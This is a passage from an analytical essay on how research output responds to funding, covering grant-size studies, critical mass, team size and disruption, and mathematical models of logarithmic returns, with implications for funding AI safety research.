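Jacob and Lefgren took a similar approach to individual scientists, comparing NIH applicants just above the funding line with those just below it, using proposals submitted between 1980 and 2000. Winning a grant led to only about one additional publication over the next five years. If these grants were as large as the average grant in Azoulay and colleagues' data, that additional paper would have cost about $1.6 million. But Jacob and Lefgren warn that their result understates the effect of money, partly because rejected applicants may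 have found funding elsewhere.

For the same reason, we can't convert the result into an elasticity without knowing each laboratory's total funding. If winning raised a laboratory's output by 5 percent and its total funding by 50 percent, the elasticity would be 0.1. If losers replaced most of the money from other sources, so that winners had only 10 percent more funding, the elasticity would be 0.5.

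*The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found that winners of a Russian grant for young medical scientists had no larger increase in articles, citations or doctorates earned than rejected applicants. Pooling the Russian data with studies from the US, Germany, Norway and Denmark gave a small positive effect. The paper attributes even this to the winners' career stage, since young scientists who already published often were increasing their output anyway.

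### Bigger grants or more grants

A funder with a larger budget can make each grant bigger or support more people. Many funders have chosen bigger grants. *How large of a grant size is appropriate?* reports that the average grant in the largest programme of China's National Natural Science Foundation quadrupled from 180,000 yuan in 2001 to 720,000 yuan in 2020.

Fortin and Currie studied how research output varied with grant size among 374 Canadian university researchers in animal biology, chemistry and ecology. A researcher with one percent more grant money had 0.39 percent more papers in ecology, 0.40 percent more in biology and 0.84 percent more in chemistry. The number of very highly cited papers rose more slowly, by 0.22 to 0.43 percent. Total citations rose faster, by 0.73 to 1.14 percent, and the data could not rule out a proportional increase in any of the three disciplines. The evidence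 for diminishing returns is therefore weaker for citations than for papers.

| Evidence | Result | Elasticity | Gain if funding doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azoulay and colleagues, lucky differences only | Company patents | 0.38 | 38% |
| Azoulay and colleagues, all differences | Company patents | 0.59 | 59% |
| Fortin and Currie | Papers | 0.39 to 0.84 | 31% to 79% |
| Fortin and Currie | Citations | 0.73 to 1.14 | 66% to 120% |
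| Fortin and Currie | Very highly cited papers | 0.22 to 0.43 | 16% to 35% |
| Meta-analysis cited by Erdil and colleagues | New knowledge | about 0.2 | 15% |

The gains for patents follow the straight line described above, and the others assume a constant elasticity.

The Canadian figures are correlations, so they overstate the effect of money if better researchers win larger grants. Researchers whose grants grew from one four-year period to the next did not publish more on average, which suggests that the figures do overstate it. Grant size explained at most 28 percent of the differences between researchers.

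Fortin and Currie concluded that funders should spread their money among more researchers. They compared one researcher with two others, chosen at random, who each had half as much funding. The single researcher's best paper had 14 percent fewer citations on average than the pair's best paper, and the pair produced 20 percent more very highly cited papers. Researchers with larger grants tended to get better results, but output varied so much between researchers that funding two usually produced better results than funding one.

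There is also a reasonable case for concentrating money on fewer researchers. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) points out that science often advances through expensive shared facilities such as telescopes, particle accelerators and supercomputers, and that past performance predicts future performance, which favours giving more to the best researchers. Spreading money also requires other researchers of similar ability who still need funding. Canadian universities had plenty of them, but a young field like AI safety might not. Coefficient Giving has had difficulty finding founders for its best grants, which suggests that this can be a real constraint.

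### What papers, citations and patents miss

All three counts are poor measures of research value, but a constant percentage error would not affect the elasticity. If every paper were worth half as much as funders believe, doubling the number of papers would still double their total value. The elasticity is wrong only if the average value of a paper changes as the budget grows. If a doubled budget brings 30 percent more papers but each is worth 10 percent less on average, total value rises by 17 percent.

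The evidence on whether quality falls is mixed. In the Canadian data, the number of very highly cited papers was less responsive to funding than the total number of papers. For NIH funding, the elasticity for patents on drugs that reached late-stage trials or approval was 0.39, almost the same as for all patents, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. Citations are also a biased measure of quality, because scientists tend to cite well-known authors more, and those authors may also have larger grants.

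Patents also leave out a lot, because medical research can change how doctors treat patients without producing anything a company can patent. Even twenty years after they were approved, fewer than 5 percent of NIH grants had contributed to a patent on an approved drug. Individual grants lead to patents so rarely that *Indirect costs and scientific impact at NIMH*, a 2025 study of mental health grants, records only whether a grant led to any patent.

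The delay between funding and results causes a further error. Of the NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 1985, only about 20 percent had contributed to a patent within ten years. A study that followed a budget increase for five years would have missed most of its effect on patents. Safety papers appear faster than drug patents, but counting them would miss techniques that an AI company uses and never publishes, as well as the training of new researchers, which Fortin and Currie expect to rise more nearly in proportion to funding than papers do.

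### From one laboratory to a whole field

*The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity*, which examines academic chemistry, separates studies of individual grants from studies of overall funding. The two can give very different answers. A laboratory that wins a grant may publish a result a few months before a competitor would have, which improves the laboratory's record but advances the field by only those months. On the other hand, a study of the laboratory's own papers misses the benefit to others who build on them. In the NIH data, more than half of the extra patents were mainly for diseases other than the one the money was meant for.

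Azoulay and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by counting all patents in related areas, including those that did not cite NIH-funded work. The total rose by about as much as the number of citing patents, so they found no sign that public money had displaced companies' own research. If Goolsbee is right, some displacement should occur, because government spending makes scientists more expensive for companies too. Both findings can be true, because Azoulay and colleagues compared research areas within the same year. A rise in pay across all medical research would affect every area, so it would not show up in that comparison.

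A study that includes such effects has to look at the whole economy, where it is harder to separate the effect of research spending from everything else. Clancy's *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* describes work by Fieldhouse and Mertens on the US from 1947 to 2019. A one percent increase in the stock of federally funded R&D tended to be followed by a 0.2 percent rise in national productivity 8 to 15 years later. This elasticity relates accumulated spending to economic productivity, so it is not a direct estimate of how research output responds to one year's budget.

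An extra researcher also costs more for a whole field than for a single laboratory. A small funder can hire one more person at the going salary, but a funder that pays for the entire field has to raise everyone's pay to attract that person. The cost is then the salary multiplied by (1 + 1/ε), where ε is again the supply elasticity. The extra researcher costs a quarter more than the salary if the elasticity is 4, and twice the salary if it is 1.

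## When does research need a minimum scale?

Most measured elasticities of research output are below one, but they come from laboratories and fields that were already established. At much smaller budgets, returns may rise before they fall, for several reasons. Research may need expensive equipment before it can produce anything. People in a very small group may have too few colleagues to learn from. A new field may lack the methods and trained people to use more money. And partial solutions to some problems are worth little.

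### Fixed costs

Suppose a laboratory needs $2 million of equipment, after which each additional $1 million pays for 10 experiments. It can run 10 experiments with $3 million and 40 with $6 million, so doubling the budget quadruples the output. The marginal return is constant above $2 million, but the elasticity of output with respect to the budget is x/(x − 2), where x is the budget in millions, and it falls from 3 at $3 million to 1.2 at $12 million.

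An elasticity well above one would be a sign of fixed costs. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 papers, 24 of which had data on funding size and research performance. Most of the empirical studies found flat or diminishing returns above a certain grant size, which varied between fields and countries. Returns may still rise below that size, but this would be hard to see in data on university grants, because the university often already owns the building and much of the equipment.

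In AI safety, a large training run can be a fixed cost. An experiment on how a training method affects a large model may require training that model from scratch, and stopping halfway produces a weaker model that may behave differently. But if 20 teams study one model that cost $40 million to train, each team's share is $2 million, and a team that can use a company's existing model pays only for its own experiments. So a fixed cost can justify a large shared facility without requiring every group to be large.

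### Critical mass within a group

University managers and governments often argue that a research group needs a critical mass. *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size* (Kenna and Berche, 2010) tested this idea on the UK's 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, in which experts graded the research of university groups. The paper converted the grades into a quality score that counted world-leading research seven times as much as research graded only as recognised internationally.

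In one model, a group of N people contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs who can help each other, so the benefits of collaboration grow faster than the headcount. Beyond a certain size, people can't keep up with all their colleagues and the group splits into subgroups. Average quality should therefore rise with group size up to this breakpoint, then rise more slowly or not at all.

| Discipline | Groups | Critical mass (people) | Breakpoint (people) | Variation in quality explained |
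|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 37 | 2 or fewer | 4 or fewer | 29% |
| Applied mathematics | 45 | 6 | 13 | 74% |
| Biology | 51 | 10 | 21 | 54% |
| Physics | 42 | 13 | 25 | 53% |
| Chemistry | 31 | 18 | 36 | 62% |
| Medical sciences | 82 | 20 | 41 | 28% |
| Computer science | 81 | 6, 16 or 25 | 11, 33 or 49 | 41% to 45% |

Kenna and Berche estimate the breakpoint from the data, which show no visible change at the critical mass. They define the critical mass as the size at which a small group gains as much from one more researcher as a large group does, and in their model it is always half the breakpoint. Suppose quality per person is 20 + 2N points in a group of N people, up to 12 people, and stays at 44 points in larger groups. A group's total quality is its quality per person times its headcount, so the sixth member adds 42 points, the seventh adds 46 and the twelfth adds 66,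 while every later member adds 44. A funder with one new post would gain the most by giving it to a group of 11, and would gain more by giving it to a group of 50 than to a group of three.

Here, returns rise without a sharp threshold. *Academic research groups*, a later paper by Berche, Holovatch and colleagues (2015), called the transition at the critical mass "barely noticeable" and rejected the idea that smaller groups can't do high-quality research.

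Quality could also increase group size, since good groups attract money and staff. Kenna and Berche reject this as the main explanation because quality should then keep rising with size until it reaches the maximum score. That argument is not very strong, because a university may stop expanding a good department for other reasons, such as student numbers. Their results are least precise for computer science, the discipline closest to much of AI safety research. Three different breakpoints each fit the computer science data about equally well, perhaps because the discipline combines several kinds of work.

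### Team size and originality

A larger team might do better work on average and still produce fewer new ideas. In 2019, Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, examined this with more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They scored each paper with a disruption index,

(F − B) / (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only its references. A score near 1 means that later researchers cite the paper instead of the work it built on. A negative score means that they tend to cite the two together, as they would if the paper developed existing ideas.

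Wu and colleagues found that 8.6 percent of single-author papers were among the most disruptive 5 percent, compared with 1.4 percent of ten-author papers. But ten-person teams were 50 percent more likely to write a highly cited paper. Most of the difference in disruption remained between papers that the same person had written in teams of different sizes.

Funding small teams may not produce this originality. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in an earlier draft titled *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, examined papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged funding from major government agencies. Among these, small teams developed existing ideas as much as large teams did. The agencies' reviewers may have preferred safe proposals, or applicants may have expected them to. Time is another obstacle for a field with a deadline. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in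 *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, argue that small teams need a decade or more before their most important contributions become visible.

The finding that larger teams are less disruptive is now in dispute. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, point out that larger teams cite more references, and that later papers are more likely to cite something from a longer list. This lowers the disruption index even if the paper is just as original. When they randomly deleted references until teams of all sizes had lists of similar length, disruption rose with team size. It also rose on their own index, which compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the scores.

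Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, showing that this average gives obscure references too much weight. A reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper can never produce a negative score. The original index gives negative scores to 107 of 511 Nobel Prize-winning papers, and the new one gives positive scores to all but one of those 107. Lin and colleagues also found that, among papers with equally long reference lists, larger teams were still more likely to do strongly developmental work. This does not restore the original claim, because a difference between large and small teams in strongly developmental work need not imply a difference in strongly disruptive work.

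Neither side has found a minimum team size for original work. Both find that originality changes gradually with team size, but whether it rises or falls depends on the index used to measure it.

### Building a field's capacity

A new field needs shared methods, teachers and people who can judge each other's work. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, looked for the point at which chains of joint papers linked most of the authors in each of nine fields. This happened at 18 authors in research on H5N1 influenza, 171 in quantum computing, 1,460 in nanotechnology and 6,285 in sustainability science. The range is too wide for a funder to infer how large a new field has to be. Research output may not jump at that point, since Bettencourt and Kaiser had earlier found that the number of articles in a field grows as a smooth power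 of its number of authors.

US research during the Second World War is better evidence that early spending can build lasting capacity. The government's Office of Scientific Research and Development paid universities and companies to work on radar, medicines and other military needs. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) found that this money helped create regional technology clusters. Places that had done more of the research continued to produce more patents, and had more high-technology businesses and jobs, until at least the 1970s. This suggests that a large investment can have self-reinforcing effects, though it doesn't establish that a smaller one would have failed.

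The space race had no such effect on the wider economy. Kantor and Whalley (2023), in *Moonshot*, used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to help identify which US industries and counties had the relevant skills before the race began. They did this to separate the effect of NASA's money from growth that would have happened anyway. In their final results, explained in the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), industries that received the money grew by 35 to 50 percent, but other industries in the same county and in neighbouring counties did not benefit. The effects were not much larger by the early 1990s than they had been in the 1960s.

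Each dollar of NASA spending raised local economic output by about $0.30, compared with $0.60 to $0.80 for government spending in general, according to Florida State University (2026). The 2023 draft of Kantor and Whalley's *Moonshot* put the figure at $1.60, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but even then they found no local technological spillovers. They measured manufacturing and did not count NASA's spending at universities or its own research centres, so they may have missed some spillovers. The published version (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) describes the space programme's economic effects as modest.

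One possible reason for the contrast is what the money paid for. Universities did much of the wartime research, but they accounted for only 1.7 percent of the people working on NASA's programmes in 1965. Kantor describes the Moon programme as speeding up the development of existing ideas. Hiring existing experts may be enough to finish a project without enlarging the field.

### Problems that pay off only when solved

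The Moon programme passed the threshold for achieving its own goal. NASA's budget rose from $744 million in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, and its contractors' workforce grew from 30,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965. The landing came three years after the programme's budget peaked in 1966, so if the programme had stopped at that peak, nobody would have landed on the Moon. Whalley argues that people should judge such a programme by how much they value completing the mission, not by its side effects.

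Fusion power has not reached its threshold. Governments have paid for research on it since the 1950s, and no fusion plant supplies electricity commercially. In December 2022 the US National Ignition Facility, which cost about $3.5 billion to build, reached a milestone physicists had pursued for decades when it got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. However, the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the electricity grid. The spending has produced results all along for someone who values knowledge of fusion physics, but almost none so far for someone who wants cheap electricity.

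The two programmes also differed in how much was known at the start. NASA could hire firms that already specialised in the necessary technologies, while fusion researchers had to discover how hot plasma behaves. A large, rapid increase in spending is more likely to succeed in NASA's situation, because planners can estimate the remaining work. AI safety probably includes both kinds of problem, as well as many that have no threshold. A proof that a system can't cause a certain harm has to be complete, but a test that detects half of a model's dangerous abilities is already useful.

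### Adding up groups and projects

A field's output can grow steadily with spending even if each project needs a minimum amount of money. Suppose 100 independent projects each need $10 million to produce anything. If a funder completes them one at a time, output rises with each $10 million spent, which is nearly a straight line over a budget of $1 billion. If the funder splits $500 million equally among all 100, each gets $5 million and none produces anything. The project minimum therefore affects how the money should be divided, but it doesn't create a minimum scale for a field of this size.

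The same is true of critical mass. In the example with a breakpoint of 12 people, 120 researchers produce 5,280 points in ten groups of 12 but only 3,120 in 40 groups of three. Once the field has one full group, it can grow by adding more groups of 12, and its total then rises in proportion to the number of researchers. A critical mass of 12 would therefore produce rising returns in a field of ten people, but not in a field of a thousand.

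Data on whole fields fit this pattern fairly well. *Allometric Scaling in Scientific Fields* (2017) reports that the number of papers per author rises only very slightly as physics, mathematics and economics grow. This increase disappears when an author of five papers is counted five times. But these are large, established fields, so they are weak evidence about a field's first years.

If projects depend on each other, combining them does not remove the threshold. Suppose a safety system works only if all ten of its parts work, and the parts fail independently. If each part has a 50 percent chance of working, the whole system has a 0.1 percent chance. Raising each part's chance to 80 percent brings the system to 11 percent, and raising it to 95 percent brings it to 60 percent. So returns for the whole system can rise even if each part gets harder to improve. A field-wide shortage of teachers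 or computing power can have a similar effect, because it holds back every project at once.

### Thresholds and survivorship

Groups that were too small to survive are missing from the data, which can hide a threshold. The smallest chemistry group in the UK assessment had ten members, and Kenna and Berche believe that most small ones had "already petered out". Chemistry may be the discipline where small groups struggled most, but it has the least evidence about them, so Kenna and Berche could not rule out a straight line with no breakpoint.

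The bias can be large. Suppose 100 small groups start. Twenty reach a quality of 40 points, while the other 80 reach only 10 and close. A later survey would find that the surviving small groups average 40, but someone starting a new one should expect 16. The team-size studies have a related gap because their main analyses leave out uncited papers. In the 2017 draft by Wu and colleagues, these made up about a third of all articles.

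Survivorship bias can also make passing a threshold look like a more reliable route to success than it is. People who call for a new Moon programme are thinking of one that succeeded. The nine fields in which Bettencourt and Kaiser found a transition all became connected communities, and in their earlier work, cold fusion was the only field whose network of joint papers did not become denser as it grew. To test whether size helps a field succeed, researchers would need many more failed fields for comparison. For AI safety, they would also need records of organisations that closed or never found a founder, because a survey of current organisations cannot show how often a budget was too small.

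## Why would research returns be roughly logarithmic?

If a problem is solved only once spending passes some threshold, uncertainty about where that threshold lies can make expected returns roughly logarithmic. The same curve can come from a field with many problems, a long list of possible grants, or a search for the best of many ideas. These mathematical results show what would have to be true for returns to be logarithmic, and records from mathematics offer a partial check.

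### One problem of unknown difficulty

In Cotton-Barratt's log-uniform model, every doubling within a range is equally likely to contain the threshold. If the range runs from $50 million to $500 million, the chance of success by the time a team has spent x million dollars is

ln(x/50) / ln(10)

and each doubling adds 30 percentage points.

| Total spending | Chance of success by then | Chance that the next $1 million succeeds, judged at the start | The same chance, judged after no success so far |
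|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 0% | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| $100 million | 30% | 0.43% | 0.62% |
| $200 million | 60% | 0.22% | 0.54% |
| $400 million | 90% | 0.11% | 1.12% |

Judged before any money is spent, the chance that the next million succeeds halves each time total spending doubles, as expected under logarithmic returns. The last column shows the chance for a funder who has already spent the money without success. That chance falls until total spending reaches $184 million, then rises because little of the range is left.

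That rise depends on the funder being sure that $500 million will be enough. Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution of difficulty, which has no upper limit. Under this distribution, after z dollars without success, the chance that the next dollar succeeds is α/z, where α is a constant that is larger when extreme difficulties are rarer. This chance halves each time total spending doubles, however much the team has already spent.

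Cotton-Barratt proposes the log-uniform model as a rough approximation. People's actual beliefs about difficulty probably form a smooth hump on a logarithmic scale, and in the middle of the hump a flat line is seldom wrong by much more than a factor of 2. The model is for problems so poorly understood that no tenfold range of difficulty has more than a 30 percent chance of containing the true difficulty. The range in the table is far too narrow to meet this condition. A flat distribution that starts at $50 million would have to extend to at least $108 billion, and each doubling of spending would then add at most 9 percentage points to the chance of success.

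Partial knowledge of the difficulty can also change the curve. If part of the work is routine and certain to cost $40 million, spending less than that can't solve the problem. If a slow but reliable method would cost $400 million, and the only uncertainty is whether a quicker one exists, there is a good chance that solving the problem will take the full $400 million. The last few million dollars of that sum are then worth far more than under logarithmic returns.

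The model also treats all spending on a problem alike, although a team has to choose which approaches to spend it on. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, studies a problem-solver who can't tell whether a failure means that the approach was bad or that the problem is hard. For example, suppose an approach has an even chance of being valid and the problem an even chance of being easy. A year's work on a valid approach succeeds 90 percent of the time if the problem is easy and 10 percent of the time if it is hard. After a year without success, the chance that the approach is valid drops from 50 to 33 percent, so the team may reasonably try something else. If failures with other approaches then convince the team that the problem is hard, the chance rises back to 47 percent.

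Wu proves that the best strategy alternates between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned ones. If the team knew the difficulty, it would never return to an abandoned approach. A funder that permanently closes every line of work after its first failure may therefore spend more than necessary to solve the problem.

### Many problems in one field

In a field with many problems, actual returns can be roughly logarithmic too, not just expected returns. Suppose a field has 30 equally valuable problems, of which ten cost $1 million each to solve, ten cost $10 million each and ten cost $100 million each. Solving the first group takes $10 million, the second another $100 million and the third another $1 billion. Each time total spending rises about tenfold, the field solves ten more problems.

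Cotton-Barratt argues that research returns are roughly logarithmic in any field whose problems vary smoothly in difficulty over several orders of magnitude. The argument also assumes that harder problems are no more or less valuable on average, and that no single solution is worth far more than the next best.

The result could depend on the order in which researchers tackle the problems, so Cotton-Barratt compares three rules. In the first, researchers know everything about the problems and start with those that have the highest ratio of benefit to cost. In the second, they know only the difficulties and start with the easiest problems. In the third, they know nothing and divide their effort equally among all unsolved problems. Real researchers know something but not everything, so their results should lie between those of the first and third rules.

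In Cotton-Barratt's main example, a field has 100 equally valuable problems. The easiest takes 1 unit of effort, and each of the others takes 5 percent more than the one before, up to 125 units for the hardest. The essay gives the total as 2,484 units, but that is the sum for 99 problems, and all 100 take about 2,610. Because the problems are equally valuable, starting with the easiest means starting with the one that has the most benefit per unit of effort.

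| Total effort | Problems solved, easiest first | Problems solved, equal effort on all |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 0 |
| 200 | 49 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 58 |
| 2,000 | 94 | 81 |
| 2,610 | 100 | 100 |

When researchers start with the easiest problems, returns are close to logarithmic over the middle of this range. Each doubling of spending from 200 to 1,600 units adds 13 or 14 solutions. Returns are closer to linear at the beginning, because the first few problems are almost equally easy. The first 10 units solve eight problems and the next 10 solve six. The field runs out of problems at 2,610 units, so further spending achieves nothing.

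Researchers who don't know how hard each problem is solve far fewer problems with a small budget, but their marginal return also falls more slowly, because they can concentrate on the remaining problems as they solve others. When spending doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 units, their marginal return falls by a factor of 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would halve it. With 200 problems instead of 100, the factor is 1.9, which is nearly logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt doubts that this effect is common in practice, because a growing field usually takes on more questions over time. A young field such as AI safety could well be in the early, more nearly linear part of its curve, but we can't infer this from its age alone.

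### Evidence from mathematics

Mathematicians keep lists of open problems, so we can see how quickly they solve them. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and found that the share still unresolved halves about every 117 years. If total mathematical effort had doubled every 25 years, for example, each doubling would have resolved 14 percent of the remaining conjectures. Out of 100 conjectures, the first three doublings would resolve 14, 12 and 10, so returns would diminish only slightly faster than logarithmically at first.

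This is weak evidence, since Bergal recorded dates and not effort. Bergal also notes that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone has solved it. The data end in 2020, before AI systems began to prove open conjectures.

A more recent example is the collection of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which vary widely in difficulty and importance. In August 2026, a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom listed 565 of them as solved and 652 as open (*Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Quanta Magazine, 2026). Erdős offered prizes of $10 or $25 for some problems and thousands of dollars for those he considered important or difficult. The prizes suggest that harder problems may be worth more on average, contrary to Cotton-Barratt's assumption. Bloom observes in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) that many of the problems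 solved by AI were obscure and needed only simple changes to known techniques, although three were famous.

Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 of the hardest and most interesting open problems and gave each of five AI systems up to $300 per problem. One system, GPT-6 Astra, solved two problems, and the others solved none. Each of Astra's solutions therefore cost at most about $10,000, including its failed attempts. This gives only one point on a returns curve. To learn the curve's shape, they would have to repeat the test with, say, $30 and $3,000 per problem. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum), so one new idea could conceivably solve all seven. Bloom thinks this unlikely, but it would produce a jump in the number of problems solved that a model treating the problems as separate leaves out.

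### Repeated attempts

Returns can be nearly logarithmic even if no problem has a fixed threshold. Suppose researchers make independent attempts at each problem, each with some chance of success. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analyses this case for language models that answer the same question many times. The table compares two imaginary sets of problems in which the first attempt succeeds 10 percent of the time on average. All the problems in one set are equally hard, while in the other most are nearly impossible and a few are very easy.

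| Attempts at each problem | Solved if all are equally hard | Solved if difficulty varies widely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 41% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 53% |

The last column uses a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 0.9, a standard way to describe chances that vary between zero and one. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds 12 to 16 percentage points to the solved share. The unsolved share eventually falls in proportion to the number of attempts raised to the power −0.1. This is a power law, but with such a small exponent it would be hard to distinguish from a logarithm in real data.

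These gains are useful only if someone can recognise a correct answer. A computer can check a formal proof, but many results have no such test. For those, Bay and Yearick consider choosing the answer a language model gives most often. This choice settles within a few dozen attempts, and further attempts can make it worse. A safety field without reliable tests could have a similar problem, since a larger budget might produce a good method that nobody can tell apart from the bad ones.

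### Grants ranked by cost-effectiveness

A funder that can rank its opportunities starts with the best, so its marginal return falls as it works down the list. The online essay *pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* derives the returns curve for opportunities whose cost-effectiveness follows a Pareto distribution. Suppose the amount of money a funder can spend at a cost-effectiveness of at least q is

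M · q^(−a)

where M sets the size of the field and a is the tail index. A lower a means that exceptional opportunities are more common relative to ordinary ones. Once the funder has spent x on the best opportunities, the next dollar has a cost-effectiveness of (M/x)^(1/a). The marginal return therefore falls as spending to the power −1/a.

| Tail index a | Room for funding at ten times the cost-effectiveness | Marginal return when spending doubles | Returns curve |
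|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% as much | × 0.25 | Approaches a ceiling |
| 1 | 10% as much | × 0.5 | Logarithmic |
| 2 | 1% as much | × 0.71 | Square root |
| 2.67 | 0.2% as much | × 0.77 | Power law, exponent 0.625 |

The last row matches what Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, assumed in 2021 about GiveWell, which recommends charities. Open Philanthropy later described its view of grantmaking returns as "logarithmic by default". If spending rises tenfold, the marginal return falls to 42 percent of its original value under the 2021 assumption and to 10 percent under logarithmic returns.

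Cotton-Barratt's field of 100 problems has a tail index of about 1. The effort needed to solve every problem up to difficulty d is roughly proportional to d, and the cost-effectiveness of a problem of difficulty d is 1/d. The effort that researchers can spend at a cost-effectiveness of at least q is therefore roughly proportional to 1/q.

In a discussion of *pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Cotton-Barratt suggested that a Pareto distribution may suit funding opportunities better than it suits breakthroughs. There may be a lot of mediocre research to pay for, especially if a funder advertises that it will pay for it. Cotton-Barratt also pointed out that other funders may already have taken the best opportunities, leaving the best remaining ones about equally good. In that case, a new funder's returns would be nearly linear until it had used those up.

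When the tail index a is 1 or less, the Pareto formula fails for the first dollars because it gives them an infinite total return, but it is still usable above some minimum level of spending. If a is 0.5, for example, all spending beyond the first $100 million, however large, achieves no more than another $100 million would if the marginal return stayed at the level it had reached by then.

### The best of many ideas

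Sometimes only the best result matters, such as when developers will use only the method that works best. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) examines how the best idea improves as researchers test more ideas. If the ideas all come from the same distribution, the chance that the next one beats all K earlier ones is about 1/K, whatever the distribution. Doubling the number of ideas from 100 to 200 therefore produces an average of 0.69 new best ideas, as does doubling it from 1,000 to 2,000.

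How much each new best idea improves on the last depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly exceptional ideas become rare. The table gives the average quality of the best idea for three distributions. The units differ between columns, so only changes within a column matter.

| Ideas tested | Normal | Exponential | Pareto, tail index 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
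| 100 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 56.1 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 9.8 | 177 |

With an exponential distribution, every tenfold increase in the number of ideas adds 2.3 units of quality, so returns are logarithmic. With a normal distribution, quality grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of ideas, so each tenfold increase adds less than the last. With the Pareto distribution, quality grows as the square root of the number of ideas, which is a power law.

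Growth can't be faster than logarithmic if the distribution of idea quality is light-tailed, meaning that ideas become rarer at least exponentially fast as quality increases. For a small positive number t, the largest value of e^(t·quality) among the ideas can't exceed the sum of these values, and the average sum grows in proportion to the number of ideas. Taking logarithms shows that the average quality of the best idea can grow at most in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

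Jones shows that researchers can escape this limit by combining existing ideas. If a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, 2^N recipes are possible, so each new ingredient doubles the number. If the quality of recipes follows an exponential distribution, each ingredient improves the best recipe by about the same amount. A funder would get these linear returns only if researchers could evaluate all the new combinations at little extra cost. If the funder had to pay for every test, its returns would still be logarithmic.

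It's hard to tell which kind of tail real research has. Jones points out that if quality has a heavy (Pareto) tail, a constant number of valuable new ideas per year is enough for steady economic growth, but if the tail is light, that number has to keep rising. Patents and academic publications have risen substantially, which suggests a light tail. But both are imperfect counts of valuable ideas, and they cover the whole economy, so AI safety research could still have a heavy tail.

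A heavy tail makes returns diminish quickly for the funder that can rank its opportunities in advance, because its first dollars buy most of the value. It has the opposite effect for the funder that has to test ideas to learn how good they are, since even the ten-thousandth test could find something much better than anything before it.

### Valuable problems that are also hard

If harder problems are worth more, returns diminish more slowly than logarithmically. Suppose a problem's benefit is proportional to the square root of its difficulty, so that a problem 100 times as hard is worth 10 times as much. Solving all the problems in one tenfold range of difficulty then costs ten times as much as solving those in the range below and achieves about three times as much, so the total benefit grows as the square root of spending. More generally, if a problem's benefit grows as its difficulty raised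 to some power between zero and one, the total benefit grows as spending raised to the same power. If the easiest problems are the most valuable, the total approaches a ceiling instead.

One discovery may also be worth more than all the others together. If the ninetieth of Cotton-Barratt's 100 problems is worth 1,000 times as much as any other, the total value of the research stays low until researchers solve that problem, then jumps. A funder who knew which problem it was would start with it, and would get most of the value once they had spent enough to solve it. But if every problem is equally likely to be the important one, the expected value is proportional to the number solved, so expected returns are still roughly logarithmic even though actual returns will not be.

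### Problems that may have no solution

All the calculations for a single problem so far assume that enough money will eventually solve it. Cotton-Barratt allows for failure by writing the chance that the next dollar succeeds as k/z, where z is total spending so far and

k = p / ln(y/z)

Here p is the chance of success by the time total spending reaches y. If a funder thinks success has an even chance of coming by the time total spending reaches 1,000 times its current level, k is about 0.07. If another funder thinks it has a two-thirds chance of coming by 100 times the current level, k is about 0.14. Their estimates of the cost differ tenfold, but their estimates of the value of the next dollar differ only by a factor of two.

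Errors in p matter more because p is outside the logarithm. In a rough estimate for nuclear fusion, Cotton-Barratt assumed research spending of $5 billion a year, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year and an even chance of success within a hundred times the spending so far. Each dollar of research was worth about $22. If an even chance of success required ten thousand times the spending so far, a dollar would still be worth $11. If the chance of success within a hundred times the spending were 5 percent, a dollar would be worth only $2.20. The formula also fails if a problem is certain to need far more money than anyone has spent so far, as with sending people to other stars, because the next dollar has almost no chance of solving it.

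Spending a lot on a problem without success is evidence that it has no solution. In the example with a threshold between $50 million and $500 million, suppose there is also an even chance that no amount of money will solve the problem. After $200 million without success, the chance that a solution exists falls to 28 percent, and after $400 million it falls to 9 percent. The next $1 million then has a 0.1 percent chance of succeeding, compared with 1.12 percent for a funder who is certain that a solution exists. The same results therefore give a funder who started with even odds good reason to stop, even though the certain funder has more reason than ever to continue.

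## How does safety knowledge turn into lower risk?

A solved research problem lowers risk only when developers use the solution, and the size of the reduction depends on what other protection they have. A better test for dangerous behaviour could remove half of the remaining risk, or none of it if the developer can't fix what the test finds. Economists have studied this kind of relationship most closely in information security, where companies pay to make data breaches less likely.

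### Four forms of protection

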